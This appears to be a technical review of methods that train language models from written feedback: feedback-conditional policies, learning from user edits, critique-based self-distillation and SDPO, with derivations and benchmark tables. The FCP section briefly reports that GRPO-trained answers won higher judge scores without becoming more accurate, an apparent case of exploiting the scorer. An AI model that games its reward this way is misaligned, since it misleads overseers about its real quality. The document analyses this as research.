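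HIR's 11-point lead over Final-Answer RL must come from something outside this ideal case. The same weights handle both instructions, so learning what makes an answer wrong may help a small network learn what makes one right. The contrastive term may also contribute, because it lowers an output's probability under the other prompts in the batch.

### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction training, and had it write eight answers to each math problem. They dropped problems where the answers were all right or all wrong, then kept one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano commented on both answers in the style of a professional reviewer. The researchers placed each comment in front of the problem, between two special markers, and trained the Qwen model to predict the corresponding answer.

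The comments describe an answer in general terms, such as "Correct and clear" or "Incoherent and incomplete". GPT-5-nano wrote them under instructions not to mention where the answer went wrong. They therefore give more information than a pass or fail, but much less than a critique that locates an error.

Training with these comments had a large effect on what the model wrote. On MATH-500, the trained model's accuracy varied with the comment in its prompt:

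| Comment in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers containing code |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% |

Compared with the base model's 63.8 per cent without a comment, asking for a good answer raised the score by 4.7 points and asking for a bad one lowered it by 46.7. Luo and colleagues conclude that learning from bad answers doesn't worsen the model's performance when it receives a positive comment. Its answers are still far from the ideal distribution, which would contain only correct answers for any problem that the base model sometimes solves. A reviewer comments on a complete answer, but the trained model has to choose tokens that lead to that comment, starting with the first. To write only answers that a reviewer would call correct,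 it has to be able to solve the problem.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, this offline stage raised average accuracy from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent. Fine-tuning only on the correct answers did slightly better, at 30.4.

Most of the improvement came from an online stage. In each round:

1. The researchers draw a favourable comment from a pool and put it in the prompt.
2. The model writes four answers to each problem under that comment.
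3. GPT-5-nano writes a new comment on each answer.
4. The model trains to predict each answer from the new comment.

Suppose the prompt asks for an answer that is "correct and clear", and the model makes a mistake. GPT-5-nano might describe the answer as "clear but incorrect". The model then trains on its answer under that description, so it doesn't learn to associate the mistake with "correct and clear".

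Online training raised FCP's mathematics average to 38.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 for GRPO trained from the same base model on GPT-5-nano's numerical scores. On three benchmarks of general reasoning, it reached 47.8 per cent, compared with 47.5 for the best method with numerical rewards. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since changing the number of weight updates per round from one to four alone moved FCP's average from 35.3 to 38.7.

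GRPO's answers eventually got higher scores from GPT-5-nano than FCP's did, but were no more accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that FCP avoids exploiting the scorer, which is plausible, since FCP's loss never uses the score. But FCP's lower scores could also mean that its explanations were worse in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

The FCP experiments relied to some extent on verifiers, conversion to numbers and data filtering, although Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without them. GPT-5-nano could see the correct final answer when it wrote its comments, the offline stage selected answers by correctness, and the pool of favourable comments came from answers with high numerical scores. The results show that comments can replace numbers in the loss, but not how well the method works when nobody knows the right answer.

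The researchers also tried comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "I'm satisfied with the final result". These lowered the average from 35.3 to 32.8 per cent with all other settings equal, so even vague reactions were useful. GPT-5-nano also wrote these comments and had access to the correct answer, but real users often don't know whether a solution is right.

Critique fine-tuning trains in the opposite direction. The model reads an answer and predicts the comment, so it learns $p(f \mid x, y)$ instead of how to answer. With the same brief comments, its average mathematics score fell to 9.1 per cent.

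### Why repeated rounds strengthen the effect

The Bayes formula helps explain why the online stage adds so much. Suppose training is exact and every round uses the same favourable comment $f$. The answers in the first online round come from $\pi^*(y \mid x, f)$ and no longer from the reference model. Conditioning them on $f$ again multiplies by the chance of the comment a second time, and after $n$ online rounds

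$$\pi_n(y \mid x, f) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y)^{\,n+1}$$

In the example, one online round raises the probability of B from 0.69 to 0.95. The resulting policy would also be optimal for the original reward with $\beta = 1/2$. Each round therefore weakens the influence of the reference model, much as DICE's rounds do. Unlike DICE, FCP gets new feedback on every answer, so it can correct the model's errors about which answers receive which comments. In practice, training is inexact and the comments vary, so the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

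Repetition is harmless for a comment such as "correct", provided that reviewers judge it accurately. Once all the model's answers are correct, multiplying their probabilities by the chance of the comment again changes nothing. "Concise" may have no such stopping point. If a 200-word answer is more likely to earn the comment than a 300-word one, and a 100-word answer is more likely still, every round favours shorter answers.

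Luo and colleagues observed this problem when the pool included comments about conciseness. The model's answers shrank over training and the loss became unstable. They suspected a feedback loop in which short answers receive approving comments and training then shortens the answers further. After they removed comments about length from the pool, the answers grew steadily longer, as they typically do in GRPO training on mathematics.

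### How this differs from direct preference optimisation

DPO needs a pair of answers, but a feedback-conditioned model can learn from a single answer with any comment attached, including a mixed one such as "correct but too long". Chain of Hindsight trains on text that includes both answers from a pair, but it doesn't subtract one answer's score from the other's as DPO does.

The strength of the KL penalty is also fixed. DPO's developers choose $\beta$, but offline feedback conditioning has $\beta = 1$ built into Bayes' rule, which limits how much an answer can gain. Since $p(f \mid x, y)$ can't exceed 1,

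$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le \frac{1}{p(f \mid x)}$$

If 26 per cent of the reference model's answers receive "good", asking for a "good" answer can make any given answer at most 3.8 times as probable. If 90 per cent receive it, the limit is 1.11 times, and the request barely changes the model's behaviour. More selective feedback, such as "better than nine out of ten answers", allows larger changes but leaves fewer examples to learn from.

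The methods also use bad answers differently. DPO pushes them down relative to the preferred answers, at the risk of likelihood displacement. Feedback conditioning raises the probability of a bad answer, but under a prompt that describes it as bad. In the example, conditioning on anything other than "good" gives A a probability of 0.973. Averaging over the two kinds of feedback, weighted by how often each occurs, restores the reference probability:

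$$0.26 \times 0.308 + 0.74 \times 0.973 = 0.80$$

Ideal offline training therefore sorts the model's existing answers by the feedback they receive, without making bad answers rarer overall. It sets no target for the plain prompt, where the model may improve or get worse because its weights have changed. Developers have to include the favourable comment in the prompt whenever they use the model. The model can also still produce bad answers on request, as its 17.1 per cent accuracy under a negative comment shows. This would be a serious drawback if the bad answers were dangerous and users could edit the comment.

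These methods also don't use a comment on a failed answer to identify which tokens were at fault. Hübotter and colleagues describe feedback-conditioned policies as treating feedback like a goal, and contrast this with using it to assign credit within the failed answer. *RELACE* (2026) uses a relabelled prompt to assign credit, by rescoring the actions an agent has already taken.

### When good feedback is rare

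A model can't learn which answers follow the feedback "correct" if it almost never produces a correct answer. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, a set of 8 samples contains a correct one less than 1 per cent of the time. The FCP experiments dropped problems with no correct answer among the 8 samples, so the hardest problems contributed nothing to offline training. GRPO has the same difficulty when every answer in a group fails.

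Luo and colleagues hope that a model can combine what it learns from mixed comments. They compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers. A model that has seen "correct but verbose" and "concise but wrong" might produce an answer that is both correct and concise. Their published comparison doesn't test this, because its test comments came from the training pool.

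Another remedy is to describe what a failed answer did achieve. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) applies this to instructions with several requirements. If a prompt asks for a summary in three sentences that mentions the date and avoids jargon, and the model's summary meets only the first two requirements, the method removes the request to avoid jargon and gives the summary a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction. It also keeps the original example, and it selects varied failures early in training and ones that meet more of the requirements later. This gives a weak model many more successes to learn from, but they are on easier tasks, so the model still has to learn to meet all the requirements together.

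Relabelling a failed attempt at an open-ended task requires working out what the attempt accomplished, and a wrong description makes it a misleading demonstration. *AgentHER* (2026) uses a language model to propose new goals for failed agent runs. It accepts a goal only if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and two judge models are each sufficiently confident that the run achieved it. For robots, *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* checks each new instruction against the robot's behaviour with a separate query to a vision-language model, which can answer that it is unsure.

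### When the model ignores or misreads the feedback

If a model gives every answer the same probability with and without the feedback, all its log ratios are zero. Luo and colleagues found behaviour close to this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-trained version of their base model. They told it what critique to expect for its answer but did not train it on such prompts. Its accuracy was 76.2 per cent with the positive comment and 77.4 per cent with the negative one, and it wrote no code even when the comment mentioned code.

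Training on feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The first few words of an answer may predict the rest so well that the comment adds little, so next-token training does little to teach the model to use the comment. HIR's contrastive term and the hidden tokens in Chain of Hindsight both address versions of this problem. Model size may matter too. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with the smallest models Liu and colleagues tested, but overtook it as size increased.

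Training on critiques may also teach a model to follow them even when they are wrong, as Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. The risk is greatest when the training data pair each critique with a revised answer, because the model then rarely sees a case where it should keep the original.

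## Learning from corrected outputs

When a writing assistant drafts an email and the user changes "Monday" to "Tuesday" before sending it, the developer gets a prompt $x$, a draft $y$ and a revision $y'$. The revision shows what was wrong without anyone having to describe it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that such edits cost nothing to collect. They also expect the quality to be reasonable, since users edit text they need themselves. They analyse three ways to train on these records:

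- Imitate the revision. Training raises $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and ignores the draft.
- Treat the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one, and train with the DPO loss.
- Use the amount of editing as a cost. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn $y$ into $y'$. A second model learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to write drafts that need little editing.

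If the draft is "The meeting is on Monday at ten", changing the day counts as one edit, or 0.14 after dividing by the draft's seven words.

Imitation makes an unedited draft more probable, and the cost model records a cost of zero for it. The draft gives DPO no training signal, because the two answers in the pair are identical and the margin is therefore zero under any policy.

### From edits to the Bradley-Terry model

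A user who edits a draft hasn't compared two finished answers, so it isn't obvious that the Bradley-Terry model applies. Misra and colleagues derive it from an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $c(x,y)$ be the draft's average edit cost. With minus the cost as the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

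The assumption, which they call the balance equation, is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the best policy produces $y'$ twice as often as $y$, users are twice as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as $y'$ into $y$.

Two texts can become a pair in the data in either direction. The reference model may write $y$ and the user change it to $y'$, or the reverse. The odds that $y'$ is the revision are therefore

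$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Applying the logistic function to the logarithm of these odds gives

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y)-c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

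This is the Bradley-Terry model, with each answer's log ratio as its score.

Suppose the reference model writes a long email 80 per cent of the time and a short one 20 per cent. Users replace 35 per cent of the long emails with the short one and 15 per cent of the short emails with the long one. In 1,000 drafts, 280 edits go from long to short and 30 go the other way, so the short email is the revision in 90 per cent of the pairs. By the balance equation, the best policy writes short and long emails in the ratio 35 to 15, so 70 per cent of its emails are short. The log ratios are $\log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$ for the short email and $\log(0.3/0.8) = -0.98$ for the long one. They differ by 2.23, and $\sigma(2.23)$ is 0.90, which matches the share of pairs in which the short email is the revision. The reference probabilities belong in the score because users edit only the drafts they see, and they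 see four times as many long drafts as short ones.

The derivation matches a DPO loss with its own coefficient set to 1, because $\pi^*$ already includes $\beta$. The experiments used coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5. In the example, a coefficient of 0.5 would double the difference between the log ratios and raise the share of short emails to 96 per cent.

The balance equation is also a demanding assumption, because the users' edits determine the costs, the costs determine $\pi^*$, and a single $\beta$ has to satisfy the equation for every pair of texts. In the example, $\beta$ must be about 0.09 times the cost of replacing one email with the other. Misra and colleagues give an example that satisfies the equation with any number of answers, but all its answers except the best are interchangeable. They did not check the equation against real edits.

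### What the bounds predict

Imitation learns the distribution of the revised texts, which may differ considerably from the best policy. After users have edited the 1,000 emails, 450 are short. A model that imitates the edited emails perfectly writes short emails 45 per cent of the time, halfway between the reference model's 20 per cent and the best policy's 70 per cent.

Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this. If users turn each draft into the best answer with probability at least $\gamma$, one round of editing multiplies the total variation distance to the best policy (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) by at most $1-\gamma$. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.35 and the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.25, below the theorem's bound of 0.325. The error bound for imitation therefore includes a term that more edits of the same drafts cannot remove.

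If users edit the imitating model's own emails and the model trains on the edited versions, the share of short emails rises to 57.5 per cent, then to 64 per cent in the next round, and approaches 70 per cent with further rounds. Misra and colleagues prove that repeating this process drives the average excess cost towards zero.

The bound for DPO has no such leftover term, and in the example DPO reaches 70 per cent in one round. But the number of edits DPO needs under the bound grows with a coverage coefficient, which is large when a policy can fit the recorded pairs well and still be wrong about the answers it would write itself. The bound also contains the factor $1/\sigma'(V)^2$, where $V$ is the largest possible difference between two implicit rewards. This factor is 16 when $V$ is 0 and about 490 million when $V$ is 10, so developers can't use the bound to decide how many edits to collect.

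Learning from the edit cost should work best when the cost is a simple function of the draft and the reference model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. The theoretical version considers every cost function consistent with the data and uses the highest cost that any of them gives each draft, so that the policy can't gain from producing drafts that are absent from the data. This maximum is generally impractical to compute. Misra and colleagues did not run the method, so its predictions are untested.

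### Choosing a policy while users edit

Developers rarely know in advance how thoroughly their users edit, so they can't tell which bound applies. Misra and colleagues train several policies and choose among them after deployment with a bandit algorithm, which tries one option at a time and learns only from the result of that option. For draft number $t$, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

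$$\bar c_\pi - \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_\pi}}$$

where $\bar c_\pi$ is the policy's average edit cost so far and $N_\pi$ is the number of drafts it has written. Suppose that at draft 30 one policy has averaged 0.40 over 20 drafts and another 0.45 over 10. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, their values are 0.19 and 0.16, so the algorithm picks the second policy, about which it has less evidence.

The experiments use two tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024): summarising documents and writing emails from notes. Each kind of document has its own hidden preferences, such as brief bullet points, and the assistant has to infer them from edits. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues did this without fine-tuning because they were concerned that fine-tuning a model for every user would be expensive and could undo its safety training. Instead,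 a language model wrote a description of the preference behind each edit, and the assistant added the descriptions from similar documents to its prompt.

Misra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. A "strong" user edited each draft to meet all the hidden preferences, while a "weak" user edited it to meet only some of them, picked each time. The final test covered 200 documents and three runs, and the strong user edited all the drafts. The table gives the average number of word edits divided by the draft's length, for policies trained on each user's edits. The combined method adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss. The last column gives each method's largest gap to the best method in any setting.

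| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

How well imitation worked depended on the user, as the theory predicts. On summaries, it cut the cost by over 40 per cent with the strong user's edits but hardly at all with the weak user's. DPO did better than imitation in both tasks with the weak user's edits.

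The theory doesn't explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when it learned from the strong user. DPO and the combined method both tended to repeat text until they ran out of tokens, so the researchers cut off repetitive passages in every method's outputs. They also chose all training settings by the probability the model gave to held-out revisions. Imitation maximises this quantity, so this choice may have put DPO at a disadvantage.

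On summaries with the strong user's edits, the bandit came much closer to the best policy than random choice among its three policies, which would have averaged 0.61. On emails with the same user, it did no better than the worst of the three. The bandit's largest gap was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined method. When Llama-3.3-70B played the user at test time, the largest gaps were 0.086 for the bandit and 0.096 for the combined method. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the evidence supports combining the two losses about as much as it supports the bandit. No people edited text in these experiments.

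### What the implicit reward learns from a near-identical pair

In an edited pair, the two answers share every token before the first change. Those tokens also have the same text before them, so their log ratios are equal and cancel in the DPO margin. If the first edit is at position $k$, the margin is

$$\beta\sum_{t \ge k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_t \mid x, y'_{<t})} - \beta\sum_{t \ge k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

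Shared words after the edit don't cancel exactly, because "at ten" follows "Tuesday" in one answer and "Monday" in the other. Here are some invented log ratios partway through training:

| | "The meeting is on" | The day | "at ten" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, "Tuesday" | −1.20 | 1.50 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Draft, "Monday" | −1.20 | −2.00 | −0.05 | −3.25 |
| Difference | 0 | 3.50 | 0.13 | 3.63 |

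Nearly all of the difference comes from the changed word. The opening is only 30 per cent as probable as under the reference model, but this doesn't affect the loss. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that when a model gives shared tokens too little probability, DPO provides no direct signal to restore it. Imitation provides one because it trains on every token of the revision.

The position of the edit matters as well as its size. If the user adds "Hi Tom" at the start, every later word follows different text, so the contributions of the shared words to the DPO loss no longer cancel exactly. These small differences can add up over a long answer. *TAB-PO* describes this problem for JSON annotations, where only a few tokens encode the decision and much of the DPO update can go to formatting tokens after the first difference.

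Two independently sampled answers usually diverge from the first few words onwards and may differ in length, tone, structure and facts. The preference label doesn't show which difference mattered. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) measured how much paired answers differ, using answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the preferred answer came from a stronger model, the two answers had 24 per cent of their distinct tokens in common and were 1,607 character edits apart on average. Pairs in which GPT-4-turbo had minimally revised Llama's own answer were much closer.

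*DCRM* (2025) proposes scoring such pairs by dividing the difference in reward by the total difference between the answers. The total combines their edit distance with the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The hypothesis is that a model learns more from DPO when the desired differences make up a larger share of the total. A pair that differs only in the corrected day would score well, provided that the reward model gives the corrected answer a higher reward.

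The kind of preference pair may also affect where in an answer DPO changes the policy. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that, with ordinary preference data, the DPO model differed most from its reference in the first tokens of an answer. In an edited pair, the two answers are identical until the user's first edit, which could be in the last sentence.

Some methods give the changed tokens more weight in the loss. *TD-DPO* (2026), developed for conversations about autism interventions, builds pairs that differ in a few key tokens and gives changed and shared tokens separate weights. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses edit distance to find the changed tokens and adjusts their weights as the policy learns.

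Cancellation also explains why partial corrections suit DPO better than imitation. Suppose a draft goes against five of a user's preferences and the user fixes each fault 40 per cent of the time. Each fault then remains in 60 per cent of the revisions, and a model that imitates them perfectly will reproduce it at the same rate. With DPO, the remaining faults are in both the draft and the revision and largely cancel, while each fixed fault counts against the draft. Over many edits, the policy can learn all five preferences even if no single revision meets them all, but it learns nothing about a fault that users never fix.

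A drawback of near-identical pairs is that DPO may lower the probability of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues found the largest drops when the two answers had similar hidden representations, as a draft and its revision often do. An imitation term counteracts this drop, which may be why the combined loss did so well on summaries, but Misra and colleagues don't report the probabilities needed to check this.

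### Corrections written by language models

People's comments are easier to collect than complete rewrites, and a language model can use a comment to write the rewrite itself. Scheurer and colleagues introduced imitation learning from language feedback in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt, its first output and a comment on that output, and writes several refinements.
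2. A selection step keeps the refinement that best follows the comment.
3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of that refinement given the original prompt alone.

Tayal and colleagues note that later methods kept the critique in the training prompt. Leaving the critique out trains the model to give the better answer before anyone has commented.

When feedback in a test asked for certain words to be removed, only models with 175 billion parameters followed it accurately. In summarization, a GPT-3 model trained on refinements did better than one trained on human-written summaries, even though the human summaries were better than the refinements. The researchers suggest that its own refinements are easier for the model to imitate. Adding binary feedback brought the model's summaries to roughly human level. These results are from 2023, and much smaller models can now use written feedback. *Improving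 Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) extended the approach to programming.

### Training the first attempt on the second

Song and colleagues replaced the selection step with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes a first attempt $y_0$ at a prompt $x_0$. The much larger Qwen3-235B writes a critique, and Llama makes a second attempt $y_1$ with the prompt, first attempt and critique all in its context, $x_1$. Their self-distillation method then changes the probability of $y_1$ given only $x_0$, in proportion to the advantage

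$$A = R(x_0, y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x_0, y_0^j)$$

where $R$ is the reward and the average is over the first attempts in a group of $N$. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and seven of the second attempts are. Each right second attempt gets an advantage of 0.75, and the wrong one gets −0.25. Imitation learning from language feedback would discard the wrong one.

GRPO would normally subtract the average reward of the second attempts from each one's reward. If feedback made all eight second attempts right, the model would learn nothing from that group, even if six of the first attempts had failed. Comparing the second attempts with the first attempts avoids this problem.

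Another difficulty is that the model wrote $y_1$ after reading the critique, but the update changes its behaviour without one. An unbiased estimate of the policy gradient has to multiply each update by

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)}$$

The second attempt's implicit reward would be the log ratio of its probability with the feedback in the prompt to its probability without it, and the logarithm of this weight is minus that log ratio. Here the weight only corrects for the sampling, and the reward comes from a checker or a judge. If the critique raises the log-probability of each token by 0.1 on average, a 100-token answer gets a weight of 0.00005. A few answers with much larger weights can then dominate training. Song and colleagues found that training was unstable even when they clipped the weights, so they accepted some bias and dropped the weights, which turns the update into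 a form of weighted imitation.

Their other method, feedback modelling, adds a loss for predicting the critique from the prompt and the attempt:

$$-\log \pi(\text{critique} \mid x, y)$$

Predicting the comments on its answers lets the model learn from every failed attempt. With rewards alone, if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, estimating the policy gradient reliably takes on the order of 1,000 attempts. Luo and colleagues found that training only to predict comments ruined the model's ability to do mathematics. Song and colleagues add the prediction loss to ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model is still trained to answer as well.

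The table gives scores for a single attempt without feedback. "GRPO, two attempts" trains on the same conversations with critiques but has neither addition. Scores are percentages except for LitBench and WritingBench, where language models rate stories and other writing from 1 to 10. The training sets are in brackets.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
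|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
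| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods more than doubled GRPO's score on all three logic puzzles. The gains on mathematics were much smaller, at 2 to 8 points on MATH-500. Seeing critiques during training was usually not enough to improve the first attempt, since GRPO with two attempts did about as well as ordinary GRPO on most tasks, though it did much better on Binary Matrix.

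The content of the critiques mattered. When Song and colleagues replaced them with only a statement of whether the model's answer was correct, self-distillation did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. Training only on the correct second attempts, as in the 2023 method, also did worse. But the critiques came from a model about 30 times the size of the one being trained, and ordinary GRPO had no access to that model's knowledge. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge, and critiques from a model of equal size could help less.

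A model trained to predict critiques can also write its own when no outside feedback is available. With up to five rounds of self-critique, feedback modelling improved answers more than reinforcement learning alone did, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds. The model has to generate a complete new answer in every round, and for every second attempt in training. The self-teacher of Hübotter and colleagues rescores the original attempt instead of generating a new one.

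## Scoring an answer with the same model after it has read the feedback

Hübotter and colleagues train a model on scores from its self-teacher, which is the same model with feedback in its prompt. They call the method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Training raises the probability of tokens in the model's answer that the feedback made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

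Each round has five steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a question.
2. A program, a judge or a user gives feedback on each answer.
3. The feedback goes into a new prompt with the original question. If another answer in the group was correct, the prompt includes that answer too.
4. The model computes the probabilities of the old answer's tokens under the new prompt.
5. The log ratio of each token's new probability to its old one becomes the token's advantage, and a policy-gradient step changes the weights.

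The fourth step is fast because a model can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel but has to write a new answer token by token.

In the yes-or-no example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the user complains because the model wrote "YES, water is wet." The table uses invented probabilities to show how the scores might look.

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Log ratio |
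|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| , | 0.85 | 0.08 | −2.36 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The log ratios add up to −2.49, so the complaint makes the whole answer about a twelfth as probable. Nearly all of the drop is at the comma, where the model should have stopped. After the comma, "water is wet" is still the obvious continuation. GRPO would give all six tokens the same advantage, including the correct "YES".

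### Why the gradient is a policy gradient

SDPO's loss adds up the KL divergences between the model's next-token predictions without and with the feedback $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

The stop-gradient, sg, tells the optimiser to treat the self-teacher's probabilities as constants. At one position, let $p(v)$ be the policy's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ the self-teacher's. The gradient has two parts:

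$$\nabla_\theta \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_v \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\,\nabla_\theta p(v) + \sum_v p(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v)$$

The second part equals $\sum_v \nabla_\theta p(v)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Substituting $\nabla_\theta p(v) = p(v)\nabla_\theta \log p(v)$ into the first part gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\;\nabla_\theta \log p(v)\right]$$

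This is the policy gradient with advantage $\log(q/p)$ and a minus sign, because training minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward. Developers can therefore keep their GRPO code and replace only the advantages.

The average covers every token the model could have written at that position. If the complaint raises the probability of stopping after "YES" from 0.10 to 0.90, stopping gets an advantage of 2.20 even though the model didn't stop there. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues compute the advantages only for the 100 most probable tokens and add one term for the rest. Kleine Buening and colleagues use only the token the model wrote, and prove that this gives the same gradient on average. Their proof holds the user's message fixed, but in a real conversation the message depends on the answer, so the two gradients can differ.

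The loss also takes the text before each token as given, so it doesn't credit a token for making later tokens better. Hübotter and colleagues tried a gradient that includes this credit, and found no measurable gain. In their main experiments they replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, because it made training more stable. The derivation above is exact only for the KL version.

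### The slowly updated teacher

Without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher's predictions more like the policy's. A model that ignored all feedback would have a loss of zero.

The stop-gradient prevents this within a single update. But the policy and self-teacher share weights, so every update also changes the self-teacher, and errors can build up. Hübotter and colleagues therefore set the self-teacher's weights to a moving average of the policy's. After each step, the new average is 99 per cent the old average and 1 per cent the policy's current weights. Another version mixes the log-probabilities of the initial and current self-teachers in the same proportions.

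On programming problems, keeping the teacher stable mattered far more than letting it improve. With the current weights as teacher, training eventually diverged, and accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent. The peak was 48.8 per cent with a frozen teacher, 49.3 with the moving average and 50.6 with the mixture. The standard errors for these three peaks are 0.3 to 0.9 points, so the peaks barely distinguish the teachers. Average accuracy over the run was about a point higher with the two updated teachers than with the frozen one.

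### Results on science, tool use and programming

SDPO can also work when the only feedback is pass or fail. It uses a correct answer from the group as feedback on the failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on university-level science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request. The table gives the best percentage accuracy within five hours of training.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
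|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The reported overall averages are 70.2 per cent for SDPO and 66.6 per cent for GRPO. About 70 per cent of this 3.6-point lead comes from chemistry with Olmo3-7B, and without it SDPO leads by about 1 point. When the researchers tuned both methods separately for each task, GRPO's score on chemistry with Olmo3-7B rose to 67.7 per cent and SDPO's average lead shrank to 2.7 points.

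On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait I'm going in circles", and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right option in 764 tokens.

The programming experiment used the 131 problems in LiveCodeBench v6 and gave the model error messages and failed tests as feedback. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used half of each problem's tests and validation used all of them, so the models were trained on the same problems that later measured their accuracy. The comparison between SDPO and GRPO is fair, but the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, listed at 40.5 per cent, is not, because that model had no such training.

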